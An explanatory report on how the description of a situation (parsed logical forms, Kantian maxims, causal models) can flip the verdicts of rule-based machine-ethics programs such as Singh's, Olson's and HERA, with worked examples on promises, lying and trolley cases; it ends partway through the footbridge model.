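# How the description of a situation affects the verdicts of rule-based ethical reasoning systems

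## From a described situation to a moral verdict

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research concerned with building moral judgement into machines. In rule-based machine ethics, a programmer takes a principle from moral philosophy or a professional code and states it in a formal language. One common choice is Kant's test, which rules out acting on a principle that could not work if everybody acted on it. Another is the doctrine of double effect, which allows some harmful side-effects of a good act but never harm as the means to the good. Somebody must also put the case into the formal language. The program, called a rule-based ethical reasoner, then applies the principle to the case and returns a verdict that the act is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Some variants pick the best of several actions, or veto an action that another program proposes.

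*Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), likens a rule-based ethical reasoning program to a chess computer, which works out the legal moves from a representation of the board. The comparison fits the program's reasoning better than its input. Chess has a notation in which two honest observers will record the same position, but they will often describe a quarrel or a road accident differently, and the program works only from the description it is given.

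### Why write the rules down

A program can instead learn its verdicts from examples of human judgement. Researchers call systems that learn this way bottom-up and systems that start from a stated theory top-down. Bottom-up systems cope better with situations that nobody foresaw. Delphi, a language model that Jiang and colleagues trained in 2021 on a large body of everyday moral judgements, illustrates their weakness. It agreed with human judges much of the time, but Singh (2022) recounts in *Automated Kantian Ethics* that an early version answered that a user should commit genocide if it made everyone happy. Delphi did not derive that answer from an explicit theory, so there is no premise to find and correct. Zhong and colleagues add that people could steer Delphi towards particular answers by rewording the question.

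*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) gives two further reasons for explicit rules. First, people will accept an unexplained odd route from a navigation system, but they are less likely to accept an unexplained decision to violate their privacy. Second, engineers should verify morally critical systems to a high standard, as they do safety-critical ones, and explicit rules make this feasible. For example, a program called ETHAN chooses among emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. Each plan is labeled with the principles it would violate, and a policy ranks the violations. ETHAN's designers used model checking, which examines every possible run of a program, to prove that it selects a plan that violates a principle only when all the other available plans are worse.

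The proof takes the labels as given, however. If the planning software marks a plan as a danger to property when it is a danger to people, ETHAN will follow its policy perfectly and may still choose the wrong plan. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) lists the chance to verify a system before its use among the advantages of rule-based methods, but also describes a related drawback. A program can include a term such as "harm" only in a reduced form, with one clear interpretation, whatever the term means in the next case. Explicit rules therefore answer the complaint about Delphi's hidden reasoning, but the complaint about wording remains, because someone or something still has to translate the description into labels.

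### A broken promise, stage by stage

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), W. D. Ross imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident or help its victims by breaking the promise. He would think himself justified in breaking it. In his view, the promise and the accident each create a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), this notion is the most innovative element of his theory.

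A *description* is an account of a case in ordinary language, for example: "Ana promised to meet Ben at three for a walk. On the way she found a cyclist hurt in a crash, and stayed to help." This description leaves out nearly everything that was true that afternoon, including the weather, the colour of the bicycle and whether anyone else had stopped.

A *parser* turns the description into something the program can use. The parser may be a person, a grammar-based program or a language model. Its output is the *logical form*, the formal statement of the case:

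```
promised(Ana, meet(Ben))
trivial(meet(Ben))
badly_hurt(cyclist)
can_help(Ana, cyclist)
```

In two of these lines, the parser adds information that the description doesn't state. It labels the walk trivial and changes "hurt" to "badly hurt". Both additions are reasonable, but neither is strictly faithful to the description.

The reasoner also needs *background facts*, the ordinary assumptions about the world that people leave out when they describe a situation. Here, the relevant fact is that Ana will not be with Ben at three if she stays with the cyclist.

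Then come the *rules*. A toy version of Ross's view might have three:

1. Whoever has promised to do something has a duty to do it.
2. Whoever can help a badly hurt person has a duty to help.
3. Where two duties conflict, the duty to help a badly hurt person outweighs a promise made for a trivial purpose.

The program derives a duty to meet Ben from the first rule and a duty to help the cyclist from the second. The background fact puts these duties in conflict, and the third rule resolves the conflict. The *verdict* is that staying is obligatory and missing the appointment is permissible.

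The rules run the same way every time, but small changes to the facts they receive can overturn this result. If the parser writes `hurt` instead of `badly_hurt`, the second rule no longer applies, only the duty to keep the promise remains, and staying with the cyclist becomes forbidden. If the parser omits `trivial`, the third rule does not apply, and the program has two conflicting duties and no way to choose between them. If the background fact is missing, the program finds no conflict and concludes that Ana must both help the cyclist and be with Ben at three.

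### Who writes the logical form

In most published demonstrations, the researchers translate the situation into logic themselves. Singh sketches a complete "ethics engine", in which an input parser feeds the moral test and an output parser turns the judgement into a prescription for action, but built only the test. Singh calls translating real situations into logic an open problem.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) classified 48 ethical machines, both rule-based and learned. About 36% took cases already stated in logic, 21% took numbers, 30% took natural or structured language, and 34% took real or simulated sensor data, with a few machines accepting more than one kind. Only 27% processed their input automatically, so roughly three in four needed a person to prepare it. Dennis and Fisher similarly found that the case studies they reviewed either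 used very simple means of gathering evidence or relied on an "oracle", a stand-in that supplies the program with the right information in the right format. For Arkin's ethical governor, a module meant to veto unlawful strikes by autonomous weapons, the designers assumed that targets would be identified accurately and wrote the relevant information into each test scenario.

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) defines a decision problem as a tuple of seven components. These include the available actions, the possible futures of each action, a set of true-or-false variables for the ethically relevant properties, the values attached to those variables, and a list of forbidden states. In one example, a forbidden state represents a rule against gambling. Whoever fills in the tuple decides, before the reasoning begins, that gambling gets a variable, and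 a consideration without a variable cannot affect the verdict.

Five years after Tolmeijer and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues still describe the need to encode all relevant information as a major hurdle for logic-based systems, and report that people must do this by hand. Language models have since begun to do some of this encoding. Hand encoding is a sensible way to study a moral theory, but it is a lenient test because the person who picks the predicates usually knows which verdict the theory ought to give.

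### A definition of robustness

Let P stand for the parser, which takes a description d to a logical form. Let V stand for the reasoner with its background facts, which takes a logical form to a verdict. The whole program is robust to framing if

V(P(d)) = V(P(d′))

whenever d and d′ describe the same morally relevant facts. Framing, in this sense, is a change in how someone describes a situation that adds or removes no morally relevant fact.

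The equation compares only verdicts, so the two logical forms may differ as long as the difference doesn't affect the reasoning. It doesn't test whether the verdict is right. A reasoner with appalling rules can satisfy it, and a program that answers "permissible" to everything always does. A useful definition must therefore also require the program to return different verdicts when two descriptions differ in a way that calls for them. If the parser is a language model, it may produce different logical forms from the same text on two occasions, so the equation can fail even when d and d′ are identical.

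Deciding whether two descriptions contain the same morally relevant facts, and so differ only in framing, is itself a moral judgement. Suppose that one account describes Ana as helping a man and another, equally true, describes her as helping her brother. For a utilitarian who counts only the total effect on everyone's well-being, the two accounts are equivalent if the effects are the same. Many deontologists, who judge acts by duties, hold that people owe special duties to their own relatives; Tolmeijer and colleagues give duties towards one's parents as an example. For them, the second account contains a relevant fact that the first lacks. Particularists, who doubt that general principles fit every case, hold that whether a feature matters depends on what other features are present, which would make it impossible to list the relevant facts in advance.

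The standard for what counts as relevant has to come from outside the program. If whatever V responds to counted as relevant, any two descriptions that received different verdicts would differ in something relevant, and every program would satisfy the definition. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider three sources for judging a moral machine (public opinion, expert opinion and the law) and find problems with each: majorities once accepted slavery, ethicists disagree with one another, and the law does not cover most everyday lies.

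*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) notes that many dilemmas have no agreed answer, which makes it hard to verify a reasoner by checking for the correct one, and argues for looking at general properties instead. Robustness to framing is a natural candidate, because people who disagree about whether Ana should have stopped can still agree that "she promised" and "she gave her word" describe the same fact. People can agree on this in many cases, though not in the harder ones.

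### Three kinds of change, two ways to fail

The easiest change to recognise is a change of wording that keeps the content the same, as when "Ana promised Ben" becomes "Ana gave Ben her word". A human parser rarely gets this wrong, but an automated one might. For example, it might translate "gave her word" into a predicate for merely saying something. The first rule would then not apply, because no promise is recorded, and the system would not conclude that Ana has a duty to Ben.

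A change in which facts are included is harder to handle, because only some of these changes should affect the verdict. Adding that the bicycle was red should not change it, but adding that a doctor was already treating the cyclist probably should, since Ana's help would then achieve little. Telling the two additions apart requires a view about what matters morally, because grammar does not distinguish them. Omissions carry a further risk, since many logic programs treat whatever the input leaves out as false. If the description does not mention the doctor, such a program treats the case as one with no doctor.

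The third possibility is a different true description of the act. Ana broke a promise, gave first aid, and kept Ben waiting. All three descriptions are true of the same twenty minutes, but they differ in meaning, so checking for paraphrases doesn't help. The toy program mostly avoids this problem because it receives the promise and the injury as separate facts. But a program that looks for the rule covering a single named act may find `break_promise` forbidden and `give_first_aid` obligatory. Kantian programs such as Singh's can have the same problem because they judge a maxim, a principle that pairs one act with its circumstances and purpose, and somebody has to choose what to call the act.

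In all three cases, a program can base its verdict on a difference that does not matter, as when the verdict depends on the phrase "gave her word", or fail to take account of one that does. Suppose Ana had promised to drive Ben to hospital for urgent treatment. If the logical form records only that she made a promise, and the rules let any injury outweigh any promise, the verdict is the same as for the walk.

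Changes that reduce one failure tend to increase the other. A very coarse logical form that records only whether the act breaks a promise and whether it relieves an injury would stay the same across almost every rewording of Ana's story, but it would also leave out Ben's hospital appointment. A finer form that also records the purpose of the promise, the severity of the injury and the presence of other helpers would include the appointment, but it would give the parser more chances to represent two tellings of the same events differently. A high stability score therefore means little without a second score for how many relevant changes the program detected.

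Researchers seldom measure either. Nearly half of the top-down papers that Zhong and colleagues examined contain no evaluation. The survey sorts the criteria used in the others into conformity with a stated ethical theory, agreement with human judgements, and computational efficiency. None of these requires describing the same case in more than one way. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) found that the most popular method is to simulate well-known dilemmas, above all the runaway trolley. A trolley problem that enters the program in one fixed encoding tests V but not P.

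## How a Kantian program depends on the wording of a maxim

A Kantian program takes as its input a maxim, the agent's principle of action, so somebody has to write the maxim before any reasoning starts. Kant's best-known test, the Formula of Universal Law, permits an act only if the agent could will its maxim as a law for everyone. (Kant's second formula forbids using people merely as means, and the programs built on it work with causal models.)

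The standard example is a false promise. Someone who needs money plans to borrow it by promising to repay, with no intention of doing so. A Kantian tests the maxim by supposing that everyone who needs money does the same. Lenders would stop believing such promises and nobody could raise money this way, so the maxim fails. The test is whether the plan still makes sense in that world, not whether the borrower would like to live there.

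A Kantian program that checks only whether a maxim is consistent can miss maxims it should forbid. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, described how a machine could sort acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking their maxims, but warned that the check might be vacuous and forbid only maxims that contradict themselves outright. For example, "Promise falsely to get money" does not contradict itself. A contradiction appears only when the program also has facts about how lenders react. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, compared three models of the test: plain deduction from facts, common-sense reasoning that new information can overturn, and something like the revision of beliefs.

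Philosophers also disagree about what kind of contradiction to look for. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if nobody could perform the act once everyone acted on the maxim. False promises fail because promising would die out. This reading has trouble with a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep, because killing depends on no convention and would remain possible however many mothers did it. A teleological reading appeals to purposes that rational agents supposedly have by nature, such as happiness.

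The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on the maxim. For example, a mother who kills her noisy child in order to sleep must want to be alive, but in a world where mothers kill noisy children, her own mother could have killed her. Singh adopted this reading, as did Olson (2026) in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*. It covers more cases than the logical reading, but it also makes the verdict depend on the purpose, so whoever writes the maxim has one more thing to choose.

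### Singh's definitions

Singh presented the system in a Harvard bachelor's thesis as well as in a conference paper. It runs in Isabelle, a theorem prover, on top of a deontic logic that can express "A is obligatory in context B". A maxim is a triple (C, A, G) of circumstances, act and goal. In the false promise, C is being short of cash, A is promising falsely to repay a loan, and G is getting some easy money. Formulas are true or false at worlds, meaning possible ways for things to be. Put into words, the definitions are:

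```
s wills (C, A, G):          at every world, if C, then s does A
(C, A, G) is effective:     at every world, s wills (C, A, G) if and only if G
M is not universalizable:   at every world, if everyone wills M, M is not effective
M is well-formed:           at every world, not (if C then G)
                            and not (if C then s does A)
Axiom (Kant's law):         if M is well-formed and not universalizable,
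                            M is forbidden for s
```

The goal matters only for whether a maxim is effective and well-formed, and is not part of the definition of willing. A maxim is effective only if the goal comes about through that maxim and in no other way, so taking the bus to work doesn't count as effective if the passenger could also have walked.

Singh added the axiom and these definitions in about 100 lines of code. Nitpick, a program that searches for counterexamples, confirmed that the original logic did not already imply Kant's law. It also showed that the logic stays consistent with the law added, by finding a model in which all the axioms are true. Singh had to add the well-formedness condition because the axiom made the logic inconsistent without it. The condition is meant to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal, such as eating breakfast,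 when eating breakfast, in order to eat breakfast.

### Lies, jokes and the murderer at the door

Some critics of Kant argue that his ban on lying would also ban jokes. Singh, following Korsgaard, answers that a lie and a joke can involve the same act, knowingly uttering a falsehood, but only the lie has a goal that requires someone to believe it. The argument assumes a "convention of trust" as a background fact, meaning that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. If everyone lied, the liar could not achieve this goal, but the joker could still amuse people.

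On this argument, the verdict depends on a single clause in the goal, G. Suppose that someone tells a friend "You failed the exam" to enjoy the look on his face before admitting that he passed. The parser could fairly record the goal as "to amuse", in which case the maxim describes a joke, or as "to amuse by making him believe it for a moment", in which case it describes a lie.

In the second puzzle, a murderer called Bill knocks and asks whether Sara, his intended victim, is at home, and the householder falsely says that she isn't. Kant's test forbids a maxim of simply lying. Critics say that it also forbids a maxim of lying to murderers, since murderers would learn to disbelieve such answers and search the house. Korsgaard describes the maxim as one of lying to a liar, because Bill has to hide his plan and so must suppose that the householder doesn't know it. Murderers who rely on deception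 won't realise that their hosts have seen through them, so the lie would still work if everyone told it, and the maxim passes. Korsgaard accepts that this argument fails if the murderer openly states his purpose, in which case the householder should refuse to answer. The verdict on the same lie therefore depends on whether the maxim mentions that Bill is lying too.

To formalize this, Singh assumes that Bill will believe the answer and not search the house, that nobody believes a statement they take to be a lie, and that when everyone acts on a maxim, people come to expect it of one another. The system returns "permissible".

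### What the printed proofs rest on

The proofs in Singh's paper do not follow these arguments. The proof about lying uses the three-part form of the maxim, its well-formedness, and an assumption that the circumstances hold at every world, but not the definition of a lie or the convention of trust. Since it leaves C, A and G open, the same proof would show that any well-formed maxim whose circumstances hold is forbidden, such as lending a neighbour a ladder so that he can clear his gutters.

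The definition of well-formedness explains why. "If C then G" is false at a world only when C is true there and G is false. Read literally, a well-formed maxim is therefore one whose circumstances hold at every world, whose goal comes about at none, and whose act s never performs. So s does not will the maxim, and "everyone wills M" is false at every world. Because a conditional with a false first half counts as true, M counts as not universalizable, whatever it is about, and the axiom forbids it. When Nitpick tested the original logic, it found a small counterexample of this kind, with one person and one world, where the circumstances hold, the person does not perform the act, and the goal is false.

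The proof about joking assumes the same well-formedness and permanent circumstances, and adds the definition of a joke. Unless the formal definitions let a maxim be both forbidden and permissible, these assumptions contradict each other, and a theorem prover can derive anything from contradictory assumptions. Nitpick's consistency check did not rule out such a contradiction, because it covered the axioms but not the extra assumptions of each proof. The proof in the murderer case uses only the assumptions that Bill's own maxim is well-formed and that a murderer is at the door. Singh remarks that the three common-sense assumptions are too weak to produce a prohibition and so go unused.

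A natural repair is to make the condition require only that the circumstances hold at some world without the act or the goal. This is closer to Singh's stated aim. The proofs would then have to use the facts about trust and belief, and Singh's paper leaves open whether they would succeed.

Singh's suite of eight tests did not expose the problem. Four tests concern the logic of obligation. These tests require that the system go beyond the original logic, that obligations apply to everyone alike, that obligations never contradict one another, and that an obligation to do two things together be equivalent to an obligation to do each. One test requires a proper representation of maxims. The remaining three require the system to forbid acts that not everyone could perform, conventional acts such as false promising, and natural acts such as killing. The original logic fails all eight, a 1976 formalization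 by Moshe Kroy passes two, and Singh's system passes all eight. But a system that forbids every well-formed maxim would also pass the last three. No test requires a verdict of "permissible" or describes the same act in two ways.

Before proving anything, a Kantian program would need a parser to turn the real situation into a maxim, a step that Singh leaves as an open problem. In Singh's example, a military drone could bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. The parser might produce a maxim of bombing a factory next to a hospital, when at war, to end the war soon. It could just as truthfully leave out the hospital. The choice is hard because the circumstances that matter depend on social context. In another of Singh's examples, the maxim "When I am a man, I will marry a man" seems to fail Kant's test, because if all men did so there would be no more children. Kantians reply that the maxim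 should begin "when I love a man", and then it passes. To choose the second wording, a parser needs to know why people marry. Singh suggests that future systems might use rules of thumb about "moral closeness" or learn from data how to write maxims.

### Olson's universal law

Olson leaves the circumstances out of a maxim, which has the form "I will do this act for this purpose". The logic has operators for willing something and for an act's causing something. It assumes that no agent wills both a thing and its opposite, and that an agent who wills a thing also wills whatever follows from it. Acting on a maxim implies that the act brings about the purpose. A maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows when the agent wills both the maxim and the corresponding universal law.

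That law comes from a substitution. Olson's agent, Karli, plans a false promise to Jan in order to have money for travel. A universal law can't require everyone to deceive Jan in particular, so the names have to give way to variables. The agent's name and every name in the purpose become "all", and any other name in the act becomes "some":

```
maxim:  For( Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)),  HasTravelMoney(karli) )

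law:    for all a: if a wills HasTravelMoney(a),
        then for some b: Does(a, falsePromise(b))
```

Under the universal law, everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The proof also needs three background facts: someone besides Karli wants travel money, a promise raises money only if the lender believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. False promises would therefore raise no money under this law, yet Karli's maxim requires hers to raise money.

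However, the last background fact is so strong that the universal law is not needed. If a single false promise anywhere destroys belief in all promises, Karli's own false promise defeats her plan even if no one copies it. Olson acknowledges that real promising survives occasional breaches and that "all" and "some" cannot express this.

Olson's other examples show the role of the purpose more clearly. Cutting Jan with a knife to kill her and take a job is forbidden, but a surgeon may cut a willing patient to save her life, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did it. Olson counts this as an advantage over systems that need a hand-written exception to "do not harm". A maxim of never helping others, so as to have time for leisure, is forbidden because everyone needs help at some point to stay alive. Olson defines an act as obligatory if omitting it for the same purpose is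 forbidden, so the resulting duty is, oddly, to help someone in order to have leisure.

### One murder, three purposes

The substitution treats a name differently depending on whether it appears in the purpose. For example, the clause "jan = jan" is trivially true, but adding it to the purpose of Karli's promise puts Jan's name there, so the name becomes "all". The resulting law is that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to everyone. Olson's rules allow this because any formula of ordinary first-order logic can serve as a purpose.

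A change like this can reverse a verdict. In Olson's murder example, Karli plans to murder Jan, the other candidate, to be hired over her and hold the job securely. The first row of the table gives Olson's version. The second and third rows are not in his paper and were constructed for this report from his definitions. All three rows share two background facts, lightly simplified from Olson's: Ben wants to be hired over Karli and hold the same job securely, and no murder victim holds a job securely.

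| Purpose of murdering Jan | Universal law | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| To be hired over Jan and hold the job securely | Everyone who wants to be hired over someone and hold a job securely murders that person | Forbidden |
| To hold the job securely | Everyone who wants to hold a job securely murders someone | Permissible |
| To hold the job securely, and Jan is Jan | Everyone who wants to hold a job securely murders everyone | Forbidden |

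Under Olson's wording, the law makes Ben murder Karli. She then doesn't hold the job that her maxim requires her to hold, so the maxim fails. In the second row, the law makes Ben murder somebody, but not necessarily Karli, so no contradiction follows and the logic permits the murder. Adding "Jan is Jan" restores the contradiction. Anyone who wants a secure job also wants a secure job and a triviality, so the law now makes Ben murder everyone, including Karli.

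A defender of the logic could restore the verdict in the second row by adding another background fact, for example that nobody's job is secure where applicants kill for jobs. That belief is reasonable, but the person who adds it has already noticed that the logic permitted a murder, and a wrong verdict won't be as easy to notice in a less obvious case. A stricter account of causation might also exclude "Jan is Jan", because no murder brings it about, and Olson plans to adopt a richer account. A stricter account would not change the first two rows, since both state purposes that the murder could serve, and Karli could sincerely give either.

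Olson points out a more familiar weakness in the description of the act. If the murder appears in the maxim as "destroying a collection of cells", which is true, the logic may permit it, because everyone who wants a job could destroy some cells, for instance by scratching an arm, without interfering with anyone else. Olson takes the maxim as given, calls this a sincere limitation, and grants that choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgement.

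### Anscombe's objection and the tailored maxim

This problem is older than machine ethics. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) wrote that it never occurred to Kant that a lie could be relevantly described as anything but just a lie, for example as a lie in particular circumstances. She argued that his universal law test is "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description".

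O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, illustrates the problem with an example from Anscombe's *Intention*. A man moving his arm up and down is also pumping water into a cistern, poisoning a water supply, poisoning the people in a villa, and killing a group of war criminals. All of these descriptions are true, but they differ in moral significance. Anscombe raised this problem against Mill's utilitarianism as well as against Kant, and O'Neill argues that if it is a problem, it affects nearly every approach to ethics, including the Aristotelian one that Anscombe preferred. That is a fair defence of Kant, but it doesn't help a program much, because human readers bring some sense of what matters to the case and the program has only the formula.

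The tailoring objection is that anyone could exploit the gap by adding details to a maxim until almost nobody else fits it. Singh's example is a maxim of lying for easy money "when my name is John Doe". If only people called John Doe lied, others would go on trusting what they heard and the lies would work, so the maxim passes.

In Singh's logic, the act in a maxim has a slot for a person, but the circumstances are a sentence that is true or false at a world. Making this maxim universal therefore gives "whenever my name is John Doe, everyone lies", not "everyone called John Doe lies". That happens to block the trick, but it would also distort ordinary maxims. "When I am the surgeon on duty, I will operate" becomes a law under which everybody operates whenever I am on duty.

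### Restricting the form of the maxim

Singh's well-formedness condition, even if repaired, would not rule out tailored maxims. It tests whether a maxim's circumstances contain the act or the goal, and "my name is John Doe" contains neither. Singh recognises this but does not separate the relevant circumstances from the rest, leaving that to future work.

Olson's removal of circumstances addresses tailoring more directly, and a footnote gives tailoring as the reason for it. But the details can be put into the purpose instead. Suppose that Karli's purpose is to be hired over Jan and hold the job securely as someone called Karli. If the parser writes the last part as a single predicate, "is called Karli", the substitution has no name to replace. The law then covers only people who want to be called Karli. Ben doesn't, so he murders nobody, and the logic permits Karli to murder. This variation,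 too, is this report's own construction from Olson's rules.

Removing circumstances also discards relevant information. Korsgaard's answer about the murderer at the door depends on a fact about the person asking. Olson's surgeon is innocent partly because the patient is willing, and without a separate place for circumstances, that fact presumably has to go into the description of the act. The parser still has to choose which circumstances to include, and its choice becomes harder to inspect.

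### Finding the agent's own reasons

Another reply is that the agent's own principle determines which description counts. Singh takes the three-part maxim from O'Neill and defines maxims as the principles that agents understand themselves to be acting on. A liar called John Doe who would lie just as readily under another name is not acting on a principle about names, so "when my name is John Doe" does not belong in his maxim.

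This is a good answer when the agent is honest and can be questioned, but a program usually has only a report of what somebody did. In *A Procedural Critique of Deontological Reasoning*, Togelius built a game that learns its rules from what the player does, partly to argue that an act and its context do not determine the maxim behind it, so an observer will usually get the maxim wrong. The answer also doesn't help with agents who sincerely fail to notice what matters. Someone who really thinks of killing as the destruction of cells will act on a maxim about destroying cells.

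In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) replace the maxim with a formal action plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". The reasons must be as general as possible while still describing the agent's thinking, so a narrower set does not count if a more general one is enough for the agent.

In one example, an ambulance driver who is late for an appointment with the boss uses the siren to get through heavy traffic. A plan to use the siren only in exactly that situation passes the test, because few ambulance drivers are ever in it and the driver could get away with it even if all of them did the same. But the same driver would also use the siren when late to collect the children from day care. The driver's real reasons are that it is important to be on time and that the siren is the only way to manage it. If every driver acted on those reasons, the city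 would crack down, so a plan based on them fails the test.

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) use a version of the universal law test in which an action plan passes if the agent can rationally believe that everyone could adopt it while the agent's own reasons still held. In their example, a thief takes a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. His plan refers to "an item in a shop" rather than a watch, because any item he wanted would have done. If everyone adopted this plan, shops would install security and he could no longer get away with it. Whether shops would react this way is a question of fact, which Kim and colleagues propose to answer by asking shop owners.

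This is the best reply to tailoring because it gives a reason for removing the name. An interviewer could apply it by asking whether the agent would still have acted if the detail had been different. The reply still faces two difficulties.

The rule depends on what the agent would do in other cases, and descriptions of a single act rarely include that. If a programmer writes "use the siren when late for the boss", the machine uses it only then, so the narrow plan really is the machine's plan. Hooker and Kim avoid this problem by treating the programmer as the agent, but then somebody has to find out the programmer's reasons.

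The other difficulty is that generality removes whatever the agent didn't care about, including things the agent sometimes should have cared about. If a commander gave no thought to the hospital, the most general true account of his reasons is a plan to bomb weapons factories. Kim and colleagues have separate principles of utility and respect for autonomy, which might catch the harm to the patients, but the universal law test would never receive the hospital as an input. The rule also doesn't constrain how the act is described, so it has no bearing on the collection of cells.

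### Training the eye for what matters

The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman accepts that agents need some moral understanding before they can use Kant's test. In O'Neill's summary of her proposal, people acquire in childhood "rules of moral salience" that alert them to features of a situation that call for moral attention. The rules help people notice that there is something to test, but they don't create duties.

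In a program, such rules could be a checklist for the parser, with entries such as "does someone die?" and "does someone come to believe a falsehood?". This checklist would deal with the collection of cells, and it would include the hospital in the drone's maxim. O'Neill doubts that it solves the underlying problem, and asks what shows that the rules pick out the relevant descriptions and, if they do, how much is left for Kant's test to decide. The worry applies especially to software, where one person may write both the checklist and the axioms. Whoever decides that the parser must record deaths, but need not record the names of the victim's rivals, has settled the murder case before the theorem prover starts.

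Sanwoolu (2025) looks for an answer in Kant's account of judgement rather than in a list of rules. Such judgement has to handle cases like one from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, in which causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a lawful punishment, unless the court convicted an innocent person. Sanwoolu follows recent interpreters of Kant for whom maxims and cases inform each other, so that an agent who learns that a promise was made under duress can revise "always keep promises" and test the new maxim. Sanwoolu argues that language models have something that works like this judgement, since they interpret each word in the light of the words around it.

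As an illustration, Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini to act as a Kantian and assess Harry, who had baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first gave Harry the maxim of using such an oven even though it wastes energy, and judged that this maxim failed the test. When asked for other possible maxims, Gemini offered three. It judged that using whatever appliances are available would probably fail, and that using this oven because he can't afford a better one might pass or fail, depending on how the maxim is framed. It judged that using the oven just this once, while working towards something more sustainable, would probably pass.

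Sanwoolu takes the mention of poverty as a sign that the model can respond to relevant context, but denies that it exercises moral judgement. The exchange also illustrates Anscombe's problem. There was one loaf, and Gemini had no information about Harry's finances or intentions, so the verdicts differed only because the maxims did. Sanwoolu proposes training models on examples of how a Kantian agent forms and tests maxims. The people who select those examples would then decide which features of a case belong in its maxim.

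## How a causal model decides what counts as a means

Kantian programs that test maxims take the agent's purpose as somebody has worded it. Other programs take a causal model, a set of variables with equations that specify which events bring about which others, and work out whether the agent uses a harm, or a person, as a means. Somebody has to choose the variables, and that choice can reverse the verdict, even though whether one event brings about another doesn't seem to depend on who describes it.

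### The principle of double effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the principle of double effect, with its distinction between harmful side effects and harmful means, to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. Later Catholic writers turned the idea into a list of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if:

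1. the act itself is good or at least indifferent;
2. the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
4. there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The usual test cases involve a runaway trolley heading for five people who cannot escape. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Many people think throwing the switch is permissible and pushing the man is wrong, although each act kills one person and saves five. The third condition seems to explain the difference, because the death on the side track does nothing to save the five, whereas the man's body stops the trolley.

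### HERA's version of the principle

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent) is a software library that applies several moral principles, including double effect, to the same case. A robot called IMMANUEL uses it to explain moral verdicts to people. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel) defines the library's input as a causal agency model, which lists the available actions and their possible consequences as true-or-false variables. Each consequence has an equation that sets its value based on the actions and other consequences, and no consequence may depend on itself, even indirectly. Every action and consequence also has a utility, a whole number that represents how good or bad it is. The model also records what the agent intends by each action.

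HERA uses the but-for test of causation. One event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. To check this, the program sets the first variable to false, leaves the other equations alone and recalculates. Written `c ~> d` for "c is a but-for cause of d", the test gives this version of double effect:

```
Let c1, ..., cn be the consequences that act a causes.
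Act a is permissible if and only if:

1.  u(a) >= 0
2.  every ci that the agent intends has u(ci) >= 0
3.  the agent intends some ci with u(ci) > 0
4.  there are no ci, cj with  ci ~> cj,  u(ci) < 0  and  u(cj) > 0
5.  u(c1) + ... + u(cn) > 0
```

Conditions 2 and 3 together cover Mangan's second condition. Condition 4 is the ban on bad means, and condition 5 expresses proportionality as a sum.

For the switch, Lindner and colleagues use two equations, given here with words in place of their letters:

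```
one_dies := throw            u(one_dies) = -1
five_die := not throw        u(five_die) = -5,  u(not five_die) = +5
intended:   throw, not five_die
```

If the bystander throws the switch, the one dies and the five live. Both results count as consequences of the act because both would be different without it. The formal definition of a consequence covers only variables that are true, but the published verdict depends on also counting "the five do not die". Throwing a switch is neutral, so condition 1 holds. The agent intends only that the five live, which has a utility of +5, so conditions 2 and 3 hold. For condition 4, the program sets `one_dies` to false while the bystander still throws the switch. The five still live, so the death did not cause the rescue. The utilities add up to -1 + 5 = 4, and the act is permissible.

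In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues use the same switch model and remark that survival could instead have a utility of 0, since the five were already alive. The choice makes no difference for the principles they compare, but it changes the verdict under double effect. With survival at 0, the agent intends nothing with a positive utility and the utilities sum to -1, so HERA would forbid throwing the switch.

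### The footbridge, modelled twice

Lindner and colleagues do not model the footbridge, but their definitions are enough to build it. The simplest version has a single variable, `hit`, for the event in which the trolley hits and kills the man:

```
hit      := push             u(hit) = -1
five_die := not hit          u(five_die) = -5,  u(not five_die) = +5
intended:   push, not five_die
```

Conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 hold as they did for the switch, but condition 4 fails. If the program sets `hit` to false, nothing stops the trolley and the five die, so `hit` is a but-for cause of their survival. A bad event has caused a good one, so HERA forbids the push, as most people would.

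But `hit` combines two things, the man's body stopping the trolley and the man's death. A more careful modeller might separate them:

```
body_stops := push           u(body_stops) = 0
man_dies   := body_stops     u(man_dies) = -1
five_die   := not body_stops u(five_die) = -5,  u(not five_die) = +5
intended:   push, not five_die
```

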